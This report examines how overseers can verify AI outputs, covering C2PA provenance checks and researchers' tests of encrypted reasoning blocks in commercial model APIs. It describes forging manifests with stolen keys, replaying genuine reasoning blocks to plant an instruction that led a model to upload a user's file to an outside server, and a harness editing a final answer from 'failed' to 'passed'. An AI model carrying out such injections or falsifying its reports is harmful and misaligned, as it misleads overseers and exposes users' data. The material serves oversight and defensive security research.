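A C2PA manifest is a signed record of a file's origin and history. It can include the app or camera that made the file, whether AI generated or altered any of it, later edits, and the date. It also contains a hash of the content, which ties the record to one particular file. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, bases trust on the identity of the signer, which a certificate links to the signing key. To validate a file, a program checks that:

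1. The file contains a signed manifest.
2. The signature is valid, and the signer's certificate is on a list of trusted signers.
3. The hash in the manifest matches the hash of the content.

If all three checks succeed, nobody has changed the content or the manifest since the signer signed them. As with any signature, this does not prove that the content is true, and Young and colleagues stress that viewers must decide how far to trust the signer.

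A trusted service can add a timestamp, which lets people check later whether the signer's credentials were valid at the time of signing. This would also help an overseer if the provider's signing key were stolen. The thief could sign new reports but could not get earlier timestamps for them, so reports timestamped before the theft would remain credible.

Manifests are easy to remove. A screenshot doesn't include the manifest, and some social media sites delete it when a user uploads a file. The file then looks like one that never had a manifest. The provider can guard against this by keeping a copy of the manifest in a database and hiding a reference number in the content as a watermark.

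This recovers the manifest, but the hash in it may no longer match the image. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) explains that compressing or converting an image changes its hash even if the picture looks the same. If a website removes the manifest and also compresses the image, a checker can find the original manifest but cannot confirm that the content is unchanged.

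### Sixty combinations of signals

The Microsoft study is an expert threat analysis, not an experiment. Over several months in 2025, specialists from across the company considered what attackers and ordinary errors could do to a file and what a checker could still conclude. Microsoft has an interest in C2PA's success, but the team published its full list of cases, so readers can check the reasoning.

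The team compared manifests and hidden watermarks with fingerprints. A fingerprint here is a short value computed from the content, and it usually stays the same when the content changes slightly. The provider stores the fingerprint in a database and looks for a match later.

For the main analysis, Young and colleagues assumed favourable conditions. The provider generates and signs the file in a secure data centre, uses all three methods, and stores a manifest that both the watermark and the fingerprint can lead to. They identified 60 possible combinations of results, though they do not claim that the list is complete. Only 20 gave high confidence:

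| Attached manifest | Watermark | Fingerprint | Confidence | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, and its hash matches | Any result | Any result | High | 16 |
| Missing, or its hash does not match | Leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches | Any result | High | 4 |
| Missing, or its hash does not match | Leads to a stored manifest whose hash does not match | Any result | Low | 10 |
| Missing, or its hash does not match | Unreadable, or its stored manifest is missing | Found in the database | Lowest | 18 |
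| Missing, or its hash does not match | Unreadable, or its stored manifest is missing | Not found, or database unavailable | None | 12 |

The checker starts with the attached manifest and stops if it is valid. Otherwise, it looks for a watermark. It uses the fingerprint only if the watermark does not lead to a stored manifest.

All 20 high-confidence combinations depend on an exact hash match. A watermark alone cannot show that a file is an exact copy, because watermarks are designed to survive edits. A fingerprint cannot either, since a small edit can change what a picture means without changing its fingerprint.

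The team's judgement of eight of the other 40 combinations is hard to follow. In these, the checker uses a fingerprint to find a stored manifest whose hash matches the content exactly. The team gives such a match low or lowest confidence, but gives it high confidence if the checker found the manifest through a watermark. They note that the result depends on how detailed the fingerprints are. However, an exact hash match should justify high confidence no matter how the checker found the manifest.

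The team counted types of outcome rather than files, so the figures do not mean that a third of files would pass. The team expects most files to fall into the last row until C2PA is more common.

### Signals that conflict

Sometimes the attached manifest does not match the content, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest that does. This can happen when somebody has replaced the original manifest. The checker then relies on the stored one. Two of the 20 high-confidence combinations fit this case.

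If the attached manifest is valid, however, the checker never reads the watermark. None of the 60 listed combinations pairs a valid attached manifest with a watermark that leads to a manifest with a different hash. Nemecek and colleagues showed that an image can have a valid manifest that presents it as a person's work and a watermark that identifies it as AI-generated, and that both can pass their own checks. They classified all 3,500 of their test images correctly by comparing the two signals.

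### What to show the public

Young and colleagues recommend that public tools show only high-confidence results. If a tool also shows weaker results, it should clearly distinguish them. Forensic investigators should have access to the weaker signals because they can weigh a possible fingerprint match against other evidence, whereas the public might take it as proof.

This advice could harm people whose genuine recordings have no manifest, because viewers may start to distrust such files as manifests become more common. These files could include footage of human rights abuses from people who had no access to the technology. The team suggests that viewers may then need to be told when a tool cannot establish a file's origin.

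They also warn against giving everyone access to a watermark detector without further safeguards, since attackers could learn from its results. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that it was unclear whether Microsoft would follow its own recommendations.

### Reversal attacks

Much of the advice about display responds to what Young and colleagues call reversal attacks, which make genuine content appear synthetic or synthetic content appear genuine.

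A real photograph can appear synthetic even if its manifest is valid and accurate. If AI has changed one insignificant detail and the manifest records this, viewers who see only an "AI" label may conclude that the event never happened. The team therefore recommends showing which part of the image changed and, if possible, a small copy of the original.

An attacker who has a trusted device's stolen signing key can give a synthetic image a valid manifest that describes it as a camera photograph. Validators will accept the image until somebody reports the theft and the list of trusted signers is updated.

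Young and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations and left detailed research on viewers for later. Their analysis therefore shows that such deceptions are possible, but does not measure how many people would believe them or how much a better display would help.

### Signing keys on consumer devices

A signing key is harder to protect on a personal computer than in a data centre. The computer's owner usually has administrator rights and can replace or modify any program on it, including the one that writes manifests. Special hardware can prevent anyone from copying the key, but it offers little protection against an unauthorised program that uses the key on the computer itself, so an attacker could get a valid signature on a false manifest without stealing the key.

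According to Young and colleagues, current phones offer better protection because they can detect when an owner has bypassed the system's restrictions and can attest that the signing program is unmodified. Protection in cameras varies widely. They conclude that a conventional offline device cannot support high-confidence results and that makers need to build secure areas into the hardware. Without these, false manifests from poorly protected devices could also damage trust in manifests from secure data centres.

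Version 2.3 of the C2PA standard lets a certificate indicate how secure the signing device is. At the time of the study, there was no guidance on how to show this to viewers.

An AI agent running on somebody's laptop would raise the same concern. If the harness kept a signing key there, anyone with administrator rights, including the agent if it had them, could use the key to sign a false report.

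### Reports to an overseer

If the provider has promised to sign everything, as Flores proposes for model replies, an overseer can refuse any report without a signature. The public cannot follow this rule because most genuine files have no manifest, so people have to judge a file without one by whatever evidence is left.

The overseer also has to trust fewer keys, because they can reject every key except the provider's. A public validator accepts every signer on its list, so one badly protected camera can be enough to make a false picture appear genuine. If a report arrives damaged or without its signature, the overseer can ask the provider to send it again.

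The 60 combinations do not apply directly to written reports or reasoning traces, because Young and colleagues studied mainly images, audio and video. A C2PA manifest can accompany text only in a file that supports metadata, such as a PDF or an Office document. Young and colleagues also consider text watermarks too unreliable for many purposes. A provider could attach a manifest to a PDF report, but a line in a plain-text log would need a separate signature.

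The team considers signing in data centres secure mainly because the administrators "are motivated and can be trusted" to run the service properly. An overseer investigating the provider cannot assume this either.

The problem of conflicting signals does apply to an AI system's reports to its overseer. If two valid pieces of evidence contradict each other, the overseer should find out why before accepting the report.

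### The EU's marking duty

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, so that people can detect them as AI-generated. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, as Euronews reported in *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU for companies* (2026). Providers of systems already on the EU market had until 2 December to comply, as Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

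Some of the output an overseer sees may fall outside the marking duty. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that the Act excludes most research and testing before a system goes on the market, so an evaluator studying an unreleased model may receive unmarked text. The guidelines also advise that agents should identify themselves as AI to the people instructing them, including when they report. This does not authenticate the report, because an impostor could also identify itself as AI.

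Providers can follow the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) to demonstrate compliance. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the Commission and the AI Board have formally assessed it as adequate for this purpose. Another law firm, Paul Weiss, notes that providers that do not sign it must justify their own methods to regulators.

The code generally requires both signed metadata and a hidden watermark for images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Text shorter than 200 tokens does not need a watermark. A provider could therefore send "test run 17 failed, I stopped" as plain text without any mark.

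Article 50(2) requires marking methods to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as technically feasible, but it does not mention forgery. The code goes further by requiring providers that sign it to assess how well their marks resist copying, and whether their detector can tell when somebody has altered a mark to misrepresent where content came from. It sets no minimum success rate and does not require a proof of unforgeability. It also makes an exception to the rule that signing keys must stay confidential for cases where the provider may be unable to protect the key, such as a model that runs on a user's own device.

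The code only requires the metadata to indicate whether AI generated or altered the content. Providers may add the company's name, the system, the model version and the time, and the code encourages most of these details. An overseer may therefore be unable to tell from a compliant mark which model wrote a report or in which run.

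## Encrypted reasoning blocks in commercial AI services

An overseer may learn more from the reasoning a model writes before it answers than from the answer itself. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already protect this reasoning with cryptography in their commercial services, but they do so to stop customers from reading or changing it. As a result, only the provider can check where a piece of reasoning came from.

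### Why customers hold the reasoning

A developer's software, called the client, sends requests to these models and receives replies through an interface called an API. Many API conversations are stateless, meaning the provider does not store them between requests, so the client resends the whole conversation with each new message.

The model may also need its earlier reasoning, for example when an agent reasons about test run 17, asks the harness to run the tests and waits for the result. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* compares encrypted reasoning to a "save state" that lets the model continue from where it stopped. According to OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a model can do without its old reasoning in an ordinary conversation, but the client has to return it when a turn includes a tool call. The provider could store the reasoning itself,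 but some customers pay for a service that keeps none of their data. OpenAI's API reference, as quoted in the forum thread *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API (cookbook)*, gives these customers as an example of who needs encrypted reasoning.

Providers encrypt the reasoning partly because competitors could train their own models on it, a practice called distillation, and because it may contain harmful information that the model leaves out of its answer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, from early 2025, returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models return only a summary, according to the company's documentation from October 2025.

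The provider also has to detect changes to the reasoning, because clients who could edit it could steer the model by inserting reasoning it never produced. In effect, the provider is sending itself a message through an untrusted carrier. The client is like a Dolev-Yao attacker, because it can store, reorder or replace everything that passes between one request and the next.

### What the "signature" field verifies

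Anthropic's API returns Claude's reasoning in thinking blocks. Each block has a "thinking" field, which holds a readable summary or nothing, and a "signature" field, which holds an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. When a client sends a block back, the API checks the signature to confirm that Claude produced the block, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*.

With a true digital signature, anyone could check this using a public key, but the cryptographer Green found no sign of one in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026). Green changed parts of the encrypted data and swapped parts between blocks, and the API rejected the results, as it would with authenticated encryption. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) also describes the blocks of all three providers as authenticated encryption. As with a MAC, anyone who can check such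 a block can also make one, so the provider must keep the key secret. An overseer who finds a "signature" in a log therefore cannot verify it without the provider's help.

These conclusions come from outside observation. Panfilov and colleagues note that no provider had published a detailed description of its method by July 2026.

Green could change everything in an Anthropic block except the encrypted data and the fields attached to it, which suggests that the check did not cover the readable summary. When a block comes without a summary, Anthropic says the API ignores any text the client puts in the empty field. A harness could therefore log an invented summary beside a genuine block, and the block would still pass the provider's check.

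### Green's tests

Green published the tests on 29 May 2026. They covered OpenAI and Anthropic:

| What Green sent to the API | Result |
|---|---|
| An altered block | Rejected |
| An unaltered older block from the same session | Accepted |
| An unaltered block from another session | Accepted |
| An unaltered block from another account | Accepted |
| An unaltered block from another model | Accepted by OpenAI, but not reliably by Anthropic |

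An accepted block does not necessarily influence the model, and Green saw no effect in most trials. But in one case, an OpenAI model had evidently read the block, because its reply included a number that it had reasoned about in another account and that nobody had mentioned in this one.

Green inferred that each provider probably used a single global key for all its customers' reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues later inferred the same, but neither had seen how the providers manage their keys.

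In *Incident Report*, Kankute, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) describe an error from February in which OpenAI's API rejected a block because it came from a different organisation. They concluded that each organisation had its own key. The rejection is hard to reconcile with Green's result from May, unless OpenAI checked the organisation only in some settings or changed the check in between. Neither result shows how many keys there were, because a provider could encrypt everything with one key and still record the customer's identity inside each block. The number matters if a key leaks, since a thief with a global key could read and forge blocks for every customer.

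Green also found that encryption did not hide how much a model had reasoned. The length of a block, or just the time the model took to reply, could reveal a secret that a developer had told the model to keep.

Green reported the findings to both companies. OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce them. Anthropic saw no security implications, but said it might change its advice to developers.

### Hidden text recovered without the key

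In August 2026, Panfilov and colleagues showed that outsiders could recover the hidden text of 315,320 reasoning blocks from 6,708 agent sessions that people had published on GitHub and Hugging Face. The text contained 367 items of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords and the keys that give software access to an online service. Of these, 62 access keys, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses came from real users' sessions. Much of the other personal information belonged to fictional people in tests of AI agents.

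Only 0.3% of the blocks contained anything private, but these blocks came from 4.9% of the sessions. The people who published the sessions could remove a password from the visible conversation, but they could not have noticed one in the blocks because they were unable to read them. In a separate count of 704 private items from real users' sessions, 64 appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. Some leaks happened because a user asked the agent to remove personal details before publication, and the model listed those details in its hidden reasoning.

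Panfilov and colleagues could not compare the recovered text with the originals, so they gave each model 120 programming problems and compared the length of the recovered reasoning with the length the API had reported. In a shorter account of the study, they report a median ratio of 1.00 for all three providers, with 82% to 89% of the texts within 5% of the original length. This suggests that little was missing, but it does not show that every word was right. A language model identified the private items, so those counts may include some mistakes.

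Neither Green nor Panfilov and colleagues report that an altered or forged block passed the check. The provider's system has to decrypt a genuine block before the model can use it, and the hidden text could leak at that point without anyone learning the key. The blocks' content had therefore leaked while the key stayed secret, so the provider could still tell a genuine block from a forged one. Panfilov and colleagues call such reasoning "semi-hidden" at best, since any model that continues from it must be able to read it.

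### Genuine blocks in the wrong conversation

The check that Green tested confirmed only that the provider had produced a block at some point. Write made(b, c, u) for "the provider produced block b after conversation c in account u", and accepted(b, c′, u′) for "the provider later accepted b after conversation c′ in account u′". The results then fit this rule:

accepted(b, c′, u′) ⇒ ∃c, u: made(b, c, u)

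The rule does not require a reasoning block to be sent back in the conversation it came from, or by the same account. This resembles non-injective agreement on the words of the reasoning, without agreement on where they belong. If a model had reasoned in a conversation about run 16 that all the tests passed, somebody could have inserted that block into the conversation about run 17.

A user can also influence what goes into a genuine block by choosing what to ask the model. Panfilov and colleagues used this to plant an instruction in a block, then placed the block in an unrelated conversation in which a user asked an OpenAI model for a script to add a slide to a presentation. The model wrote a script that added the slide and also uploaded the presentation to an outside server. In another test, an Anthropic model continuing a long research session uploaded a file each time it edited the file.

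The model treated the planted block as its own earlier reasoning. Neither the user nor a monitoring program that read only the visible conversation could have found the instruction. People who resume a session that somebody else has shared are most at risk. An overseer who investigated the upload afterwards might also blame the model, because every block in the log would be genuine.

### Anthropic's preserved thinking

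Anthropic's help article *Preserved thinking* explains that the API now checks whether the client has returned a block with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. On some models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it. Accounts in the same parent organisation are linked automatically.

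For a model with both protections, the rule becomes:

accepted(b, c′, u′) ⇒ ∃u: made(b, c′, u) ∧ (u = u′ or u is linked to u′)

Anthropic introduced the context check in stages, starting with new accounts because it saw the most abuse there:

| Model | Context check for accounts created from 31 August 2026 | Context check for older accounts | Blocks limited to the original or linked accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
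| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | Yes | No | No |

The technical documentation, also called *Preserved thinking*, adds Claude Mythos 5.1 to the models with the context check.

If the context does not match, the API returns an error, or drops the block if the developer has chosen that option. If the block comes from an unlinked account, the API always drops it without an error, and the model answers without it. Each model can read blocks from only some other models. For example, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can read each other's blocks, but no other model can read theirs.

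Anthropic says the main purpose is to make distillation harder. It also says that the account limit helps protect private information when somebody shares or leaks a transcript. It advises developers who remove a secret from a conversation to also delete every thinking block after the point where the secret first appears.

The context check makes some legitimate work harder, because developers often shorten old messages to save space or change an agent's tools partway through a task. Anthropic offers other ways to do both. Developers can also drop the affected blocks, but the model then loses that reasoning and may produce more tokens to make up for it.

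The check cannot make acceptance injective, because the client has to return the same block with each later request. A client can also continue one conversation in two different directions, and the earlier blocks will be valid in both.

As Anthropic describes it, the check covers only what came before a block. If somebody changes an earlier message, every block after it fails the check. But no block follows the model's final answer, so a harness could change "test run 17 failed" to "test run 17 passed" in that answer without invalidating any block. The last entry of a hash chain has the same weakness if the chain has no signed final link.

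### Changes at OpenAI and Google

Panfilov and colleagues told the providers about their findings before publishing them. All the providers acknowledged the report, and the attacks no longer work against any of their APIs. According to the shorter account, the providers largely fixed the problem by checking blocks more strictly, for example by adding session information so that a block is valid only for the model that produced it and only in the same conversation.

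That example is stricter than Anthropic's documented rules. Many Claude models can read blocks from other models, and older accounts using Opus 5.5 have no context check. An overseer should therefore not assume that OpenAI or Google now ties every block to one conversation and one model. Both companies must have changed something, because the attacks stopped working, but this doesn't show exactly what they changed.

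Google's documentation from June 2026, before the study appeared, also shows that a successful request does not prove that Gemini made the tool calls in the conversation. Gemini 3 models return an error if a required block is missing, but developers can skip this check for tool calls that came from elsewhere, such as another model.

Panfilov and colleagues also suggest that providers could keep the reasoning on their own servers and give the client only a random identifier. This would prevent people from recovering reasoning from published logs, but it would require more storage and a more complicated API. It would also conflict with what some customers want, which is for the provider to keep nothing. Another option is to delete the reasoning after each turn, but then an investigator would have nothing to examine.

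### What an outside overseer can check

The readable text in a thinking block is a summary of the model's reasoning. Anthropic says that a different model writes the summary and that no setting returns the original. Its recent models return no thinking text by default, so an agent's log may contain no readable reasoning unless the developer has asked for summaries.

Some models also write short progress updates between tool calls. If the developer asks for summaries, the client receives summaries of these updates too, and cannot tell them apart from summaries of reasoning. When a reply stops early, the API may insert a stock sentence in place of an update. An overseer could easily mistake any of this text for the model's own words.

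Anthropic says that the summaries preserve the key ideas, but Panfilov and colleagues found many that misrepresented the reasoning, though they do not give a rate. In one example, Claude Opus 4.8 solved a mathematics competition problem. The summary describes the model working through the geometry step by step. In the recovered text, the model recognises the problem and states the correct answer before trying to derive it. An overseer who relied on the summary would have overestimated how much of the answer came from the calculation. However, the researchers inferred the original reasoning from recovered text, so an outsider could not confirm the discrepancy.

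An overseer could try to test a block's origin by sending it to the API. The overseer would need the whole conversation up to that point, including any confidential instructions, and would have to trust the provider's response. For the four models with account limits, the test would work only from the original account or a linked one, because the API drops the block if it comes from any other account. This limit protects private reasoning in a leaked transcript, but it also prevents an outside overseer from testing whether that reasoning is genuine.

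Even a successful test would show only that the provider's system had produced the hidden text. The overseer still could not read the text or confirm that the summary matched it. The provider can also create a valid block at any time, so a block cannot settle a dispute between the provider and a regulator.

Signing the whole reply, as Flores proposes, would solve part of this problem. Anyone could then confirm that the provider sent a particular summary with a particular encrypted block, but they could not confirm that the summary was accurate.

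An overseer who needs the original reasoning has to get it from the provider. In October 2025, Anthropic told customers who needed the full reasoning of Claude 4 models to contact its sales team. The overseer would have to trust the provider to supply the right text, unless other evidence showed that it came from the run in question.

Panfilov and colleagues question whether providers should encrypt reasoning at all. Encryption lets a model think about dangerous subjects without showing the user the details, and it makes distillation harder. But it hides users' own data from them and gives attackers a place to conceal instructions. If users could read the original reasoning, many more people could look for signs of misbehaviour. The researchers therefore suggest providers consider ending encryption for older models.

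Readable reasoning would still need a public-key signature that covers its context, because anyone who handled the log could edit plain text.
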